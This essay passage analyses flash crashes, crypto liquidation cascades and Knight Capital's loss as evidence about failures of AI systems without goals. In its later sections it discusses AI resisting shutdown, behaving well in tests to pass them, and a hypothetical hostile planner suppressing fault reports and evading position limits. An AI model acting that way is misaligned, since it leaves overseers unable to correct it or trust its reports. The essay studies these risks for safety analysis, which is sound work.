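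Diversifying across more assets gave losses more ways to spread when leverage was high. When leverage was lower, it made collapses rarer, but the few that happened usually affected nearly all the funds.

The crashes spread within minutes, and the researchers concluded that precautions might work better than intervention afterwards. The most effective way to gain time was to let funds slightly exceed their leverage limit before they had to sell. That would shift some risk to the lenders, who might recover less if prices kept falling.

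The leverage figures should not be used as thresholds for real funds, because all the simulated funds had the same capital and leverage, none could profit from falling prices, and the researchers had no data on how much leeway lenders give. No chain of fund failures followed the crashes of 2010 or 2016. The simulation is useful because it shows how a rebound could fail even if the assets' long-term value had not changed.

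### Forced closures on 10 October 2025

Forced selling has happened on a large scale in cryptocurrency markets. Much of the trading there is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. Some exchanges let traders hold positions up to 125 times their deposits, according to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025). When a trader's deposit can barely cover the loss on a position, the exchange's software automatically closes, or liquidates, the position.

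In Chitra's example, a trader deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 that a price will rise. The exchange can liquidate the position after a 9% fall, because a 10% fall would use up the whole deposit. If the price later returns to its starting point, the trader gets nothing back.

On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 12% (Bloomberg, *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations*, 2025) and reached a low of $104,782.88 (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *After record crypto crash, a rush to hedge against another freefall*). Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, the most on record (Garcia Seuma, *Where does the criticality live?*, 2026). Each forced sale went through at whatever price was available and pushed other traders closer to liquidation, much as stop-loss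 orders had triggered one another in 2010.

The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. In Chitra's example, the owner of a $10,000 position loses $1,000. Nobody has published a reliable total for the losses.

By Monday, Bitcoin was back near $115,000 and the total value of all cryptocurrencies had risen to $4.01 trillion, according to Fortune (2025). A 12% fall to Friday's low implies a starting price of about $119,000, so Bitcoin had regained roughly 70% of its loss. Because the tariff announcement was genuine news, it is impossible to say whether Bitcoin should have regained the rest, and the event does not fit the definition of a flash crash. It is still useful here because it shows that the rebound did nothing for people whose positions software had already closed.

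Some traders who had bet correctly on a fall also lost their positions. When losing traders' deposits do not cover their losses and the exchange's reserves run out, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side to stay solvent, a process called auto-deleveraging. On 10 October Hyperliquid used it to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, or $175 million a minute, slightly faster than Knight had built up its unwanted position. Hyperliquid's software worked as designed, and the closures were irreversible.

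Chitra estimated that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from these traders than it needed to. But Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, point out that Chitra's theory treats the process as a deduction from winners' profits, whereas exchanges close positions. They also cite an analysis of Hyperliquid's public records which found that many of the closures happened near the lowest prices. A trader who had sold Bitcoin short at $119,000 and was forced to buy it back at $105,000 would have locked in a profit of $14,000. After the rebound, the same position would have shown a profit of only $4,000 by Monday, so the forced closure would have left the trader better off.

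Results varied from trader to trader because the closures came in several waves. The law firm Seward & Kissel describes a worse case, in which a trader holds a short position to protect other investments. If the exchange closes the short position, the rest of the portfolio loses its protection and may face liquidation.

### Compensation and the thinner market afterwards

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, acknowledged technical problems and paid about $283 million in compensation to users affected when three tokens briefly lost their normal value on the exchange, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Binance maintained that the wider crash came first and that the tokens did not cause it. Two days later, it promised another $300 million for users who had suffered forced liquidations and $100 million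 in low-interest loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

Compensation from an exchange, unlike the cancellations of 2010, lets people who bought at the lowest prices keep their gains. It therefore does less to discourage people from buying in the next crash, but it depends on an exchange that is willing and able to pay.

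The operator of a smaller market made a similar promise in July 2026, after $59 million of positions in a Hyperliquid contract tied to shares in the chip maker SK Hynix were liquidated within minutes. The operator said it would cover losses from the "anomalous portion" of the price move, according to Allium's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes*. Someone must then decide, without the traders' input, which part of the move was anomalous.

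Prices can also recover while the market remains fragile. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, followed five Hyperliquid contracts for 23 days after 10 October. The gap between the best buying and selling prices returned to within 1.2 times its earlier level in all five, but in four of them the amount on offer at those prices was still only 66% to 79% of its earlier level. A small trade cost about the same as before the crash, while a large one would probably have moved the price further. Five contracts on one exchange are too few to generalize from, but the result is a reason to check the order book as well as the price when judging whether a market has recovered.

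### Evidence that would show markets correcting themselves

To test whether markets reliably correct their own mistakes, researchers would have to select abrupt moves by size and speed alone, rather than collect more examples of rebounds, and then compare the later price with a value that the crash could not have affected. Exchange-traded funds are good candidates because researchers can add up the value of a fund's holdings. If fund prices nearly always returned to that value within minutes, even without trading pauses or cancelled trades, the claim that markets reliably correct themselves would be much stronger. It would be weaker if many prices stayed far below that value or recovered only after an exchange intervened.

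The sample would also have to be large. Garcia Seuma looked for warning signs before seven Bitcoin crashes, including the record-breaking one in October 2025. A market close to a tipping point should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading should resemble the previous one more closely. Before the October crash, the balance between aggressive buying and selling behaved this way in 29 of 39 versions of the test. Before a crash in August 2024, it did so in only one of 39. A researcher who studied only the October crash would have reported a warning sign that did not exist before the August one.

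Even a large sample of prices would not show who sold at the bottom or how much they lost. Adding up those losses requires records of who traded, and the E-mini's records are confidential. Hyperliquid's are public, so researchers can follow individual accounts through a crash there. But Bitcoin has no earnings or underlying holdings, so it is very hard to say what its price should have been.

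## What the cases say about failures of AI systems without goals

None of the trading programs in these accidents resisted being switched off. Some researchers think AI systems without persistent goals would be much safer than systems that plan, partly because people could correct their failures. Others treat the market accidents as warnings about AI.

### Why a system without goals might be easier to correct

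*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contrasts a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown with losing control of a capable AI that seeks power. A meltdown can do terrible damage, but the contamination does not try to evade the people cleaning it up. An AI whose goals conflicted with its makers' might try to evade the people correcting it, and it might also behave well in tests in order to pass them.

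*The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why a system might resist shutdown, which is that it has a better chance of achieving almost any objective if it keeps running. Suppose a planning program has to sell a fund's shares by the end of the day. If its owner switches it off at noon, some shares will remain unsold, so the program will favor plans in which nobody switches it off. A stop-loss order does not compare plans, so it has no such preference. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a difficulty for designers, since persistence also makes an agent useful. An agent that gives up at every setback can't complete a long project, but extreme persistence becomes resistance to correction.

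Some researchers therefore want to build AI systems without goals where they can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would assist human researchers and act as a guardrail against riskier AI agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a guardrail of this kind that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do irreversible harm, and block the action if the chance was above 1%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the more modest suggestion of making AI systems more like tools or services than broadly autonomous agents.

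The argument about incentives is sound as far as it goes. But it is easy to slide from "the system will not resist" to "people can correct its failures in time", and the second claim depends on speed as well as motives. With a term added for resistance, the condition for timely correction becomes

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + delay from resistance < recovery window.

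An AI system without goals doesn't resist correction, so resistance adds no delay. People will probably also notice and diagnose a failure sooner if the system isn't hiding it. But the other four delays can still add up to more than the recovery window.

### How writers on AI risk have used the crashes

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the Flash Crash a digression. Its programs were not particularly intelligent, and Bostrom considers the threat they posed "fundamentally different" from that of a superintelligent machine. He still draws three lessons from it. Simple programs can interact in complicated and unexpected ways. A program can do great damage if it keeps acting on a sensible assumption, such as that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, after the assumption has become false. Automation also helped to end the crash as well as cause it, because CME had foreseen that prices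 might move too fast for people and had made its trading pause automatic.

The order data support that last lesson, at least for the chain of stop-loss orders that the pause interrupted.

Scharre uses the Flash Crash as a warning about autonomous weapons. He compares a person supervising high-speed trading to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a highway, who has a steering wheel but is really a passenger. Regulators can pause markets, but in war there is nobody to call a "time out". In his book *Army of None* (2018), he adds Knight Capital. He likens its accident to a runaway gun, because the damage stayed largely within one company, and the Flash Crash to a forest fire. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) cites both this book and Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the crash.

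According to *Army of None*, Knight's program could not be stopped because its developers had not installed a "kill switch". The SEC's findings, however, indicate that Knight's staff could disconnect the router but had no guidance on when to do so. A developer who relied on *Army of None* might think that adding an off switch to an AI system would solve the problem.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the Flash Crash as an example of a feedback loop, in which each program's actions change the conditions that the others respond to. Competition pushes trading firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and Hammond and colleagues expect more instability as fast AI agents spread. They also worry that a handful of AI models could make decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. Simulations with language-model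 traders have since illustrated this danger.

One proposal is that regulators could require pauses between interacting systems, or a return to earlier strategies when behavior crosses a threshold. CME's experience supports pauses. Knight's shows that going back to an earlier version can be risky, because its staff spread the fault by doing so.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the idea to shopping. If millions of people let AI agents buy for them, one seller's small price cut could lead huge numbers of customers to switch at once, and the seller's reaction could set off another switch. Feedback loops of this speed and size would be new outside high-frequency trading.

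Much of this literature puts the market's loss in the 2010 Flash Crash at about $1 trillion. That was the fall in the value of all shares at the lowest point, and prices recovered most of it within half an hour. A better measure of lasting harm is what people lost by selling. On share sales at discounts of 10% or more that were not cancelled, they lost at most about $210 million. This leaves out futures and sales at smaller discounts, but it is thousands of times less than $1 trillion. Carlsmith uses damage of more than $1 trillion as a rough threshold for high-impact power-seeking by AI. The Flash Crash comes close to that threshold only if one counts losses that were reversed the same afternoon.

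### Harm without a goal

The cases show that software can do serious harm without having a goal. Power Peg nearly ruined Knight with unwanted trades, although it had no goal that those trades served.

Human intentions do not explain Knight's loss. The firm wanted to make money, but nobody there wanted the trades that caused the loss. Sarao, by contrast, admitted to spoofing, which he did to mislead other traders. People can use software without goals to do deliberate harm, and a more capable program would let them do more of it.

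Failures without goals need not look random, either. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide an AI model's errors into bias, meaning the errors it makes consistently, and variance, meaning those that change from one attempt to the next. They measure

incoherence = error from variance / total error.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose errors scatter around the right answer scores 1. In several of the paper's experiments, larger and more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones, though the pattern varied. The paper suggests that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

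Knight had an industrial accident of this kind, yet Power Peg would have scored close to 0 because it made the same mistake every time it was given the same order. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a system has a goal. Consistent mistakes can also be more expensive than random ones. If a program buys too much of one stock and too little of the next, some of its errors may cancel out, but Power Peg's mistakes kept adding to Knight's position.

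### Too late without any resistance

The cases also support the claim that people may fail to correct a system in time even if it does not resist. During the 40 seconds of sterling's fall, nobody could have identified which programs were selling, so it made no practical difference whether they would have stopped on command.

Knight's accident is better evidence about AI systems that work at an ordinary pace, because its staff had 45 minutes to correct the error and the program did nothing to mislead them.

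People can also have the time and power to intervene and decide not to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, an automated US missile defense system, shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues write that the system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted it. Later US Army research, which Scharre cites, found that Patriot operators had an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

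A command to stop also has to reach the system. *Army of None* describes a US Army drone that flew more than 600 miles in 2017 after its operators lost control, then crashed in a Colorado forest. Software kill switches for weapons are likewise useful only if the communications link works and the weapon still responds to commands (Defense One, 2015).

The Citigroup trader stopped the mistaken sale within 14 minutes, so these cases don't support the stronger claim that people will always be too late.

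The absence of goals also helps people who design safeguards. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, Power Peg would have stopped there. A program that could plan, and had a goal that required more trading, might have looked for an account with no limit or split its trades among several accounts. An automatic limit is therefore more reliable against software that does not plan, provided someone sets it up before the failure.

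### Whether the damage stays limited

The cases partly support the idea that failures of AI systems without goals stay limited. On 6 May 2010, the Dow closed 3.2% below the previous day's level, which suggested "a correction rather than a catastrophe" to Chesterman (2020). Most of the harm to Knight's customers and to the pound's price was also brief.

Most of the limits, however, came from outside the failing programs, such as CME's pause, Knight's own staff and the return of buyers for the pound. The exception was the mutual fund's program in 2010, which stopped by itself once it had filled its order.

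An AI system in another setting might not have these protections. Carlsmith writes that the harm from a bridge failure or a plane crash is limited, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can become harder to contain as it spreads. He uses the virus to illustrate the danger of AI that seeks power, but it also shows that a failure can spread without any goal, because a virus and its copies keep replicating without a plan.

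Software can do the same if a fault makes it copy itself, or if its output triggers other programs, which then trigger more. Whether the damage stays limited then depends on how the failure grows and what it encounters.

### Whether such a failure could be catastrophic

The market accidents are poor evidence on whether an AI system without goals could cause a catastrophe, meaning permanent harm on the scale of a whole society. None of the four accidents, in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2022, caused one, but four is a very small sample. If each had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 6% chance that none of them caused one. The record would therefore be only mildly surprising even if the risk were that high.

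The thousands of mini flash crashes in US shares form a much longer record, and none caused a catastrophe. But each lasted only seconds and usually involved one share, so they provide little evidence about a rare failure that spreads through many systems.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the Flash Crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI. Firms spent years handing trading over to machines, and then the market collapsed in minutes. The paper acknowledges that nobody died or lost their autonomy. The slow build-up can make correction harder, because people become reluctant to switch off software they depend on, as Knight depended on its router.

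In the 2010 flash crash, people kept every kind of control over the market that would matter for a catastrophe, since they could still cancel trades and change the rules. Any loss of control lasted less than an hour.

An incident outside finance is better evidence that simple software could contribute to a catastrophe. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it made no sense for the United States to start a war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Scharre notes that nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have reacted to a report of an attack. The warning system had no goals, but it was dangerous because its reports might lead people to launch nuclear weapons.

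### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Markets have unusually good ways of limiting and undoing damage. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, and buyers can compare a share's price with what it was a few minutes earlier. Because of these protections, the market accidents are a bad guide to failures that injure people or release something harmful into the environment. For example, if an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a nurse gives it, nobody can cancel the dose.

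A pause may work less well outside a market. After a Patriot battery shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces kept the batteries on standby to stop them firing automatically. On 2 April, one battery detected a missile that did not exist. Its operator switched it to "ready", not realizing or not remembering that it would then fire by itself, and it shot down a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. Of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, two hit friendly aircraft. Operators then halted the system, and Scharre thinks that a version nobody could stop might have shot down more.

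Failures of modern AI may also be harder to diagnose. Knight's engineers could in principle have read Power Peg's code and found the missing counter, but a neural network learns from examples and has no list of rules to read. Scharre describes image-recognition networks that identified animals, with more than 99.6% confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The people who build such a system may be unable to tell why it failed, which could lengthen the response time even when the failure is slow.

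AI systems often leave more time for correction than automated markets did, which also weakens the comparison. Most AI systems write text, sort documents or advise people, and someone often has minutes or hours to check the result before anything irreversible happens. Bradford Tousley, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that he did not expect a "flash war" on the timescale of a flash crash. Even a hypersonic weapon takes about 20 minutes to travel 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where events can go wrong in milliseconds.

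Even a slow failure can continue if nobody notices it. *Army of None* recounts how two booksellers' programs set the price of a biology book on Amazon. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. A few hours later, the rival set its own at 1.270589 times that price. Both prices rose by about 27% a day, until the book cost $23,698,655.93. At that rate, the price would take about 51 days to climb from $135, roughly what the book cost after someone stepped in. The error did little harm because nobody had to buy the book, but the sellers had weeks to correct it and let the price grow by a factor of more than 100,000.

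Trading programs compete with one another, and firms keep their methods secret, so the programs' interactions are harder to foresee than those in a hospital or factory that runs all its own software. Markets are therefore most comparable to AI agents that belong to different owners, act quickly and respond to one another, and much less comparable to a single AI system whose output someone reads before acting on it.

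### A planning system with the same forty-five minutes

A planning system with hostile aims could have done much more harm with Knight's access to the market. Power Peg's bad trades benefited whoever happened to be on the other side. A planner working for a thief could have bought shares through another account beforehand, used Knight's money to push up the price, and then sold them. It would also have had a reason to keep the 33 Account looking normal and to suppress the 97 e-mails identifying the fault.

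*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly argues that AI agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit an event like the Flash Crash than trading algorithms had in 2010, and that they might trigger one strategically. The planning programs in the Wharton simulations have already learned to create price reversals for profit.

This objection is a good reason to worry more about planning systems, and to prefer software without goals where it can do the same job. But it only compares the sizes of two risks, and the smaller risk remains. Failures of systems without goals may also be more common. If they happened 100 times as often as failures of planning systems and did a hundredth of the damage each time, the total harm would be the same. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the calculation stops being useful if a hostile AI could do permanent harm to everyone, since no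 number of smaller accidents adds up to that.

Faulty programs and hostile ones need partly different remedies. An automatic limit on a firm's position would restrain both, at least until the hostile program found a way around it. Tests for deception would not have helped Knight, because Power Peg's failure involved no deception. A second technician checking the eighth server would have prevented Knight's accident, but would do little against a system that plans to pass inspection. A company that chose an AI system without goals but left out the automatic limits, because it expected to be able to switch the system off, would give up some of the safety it had gained.
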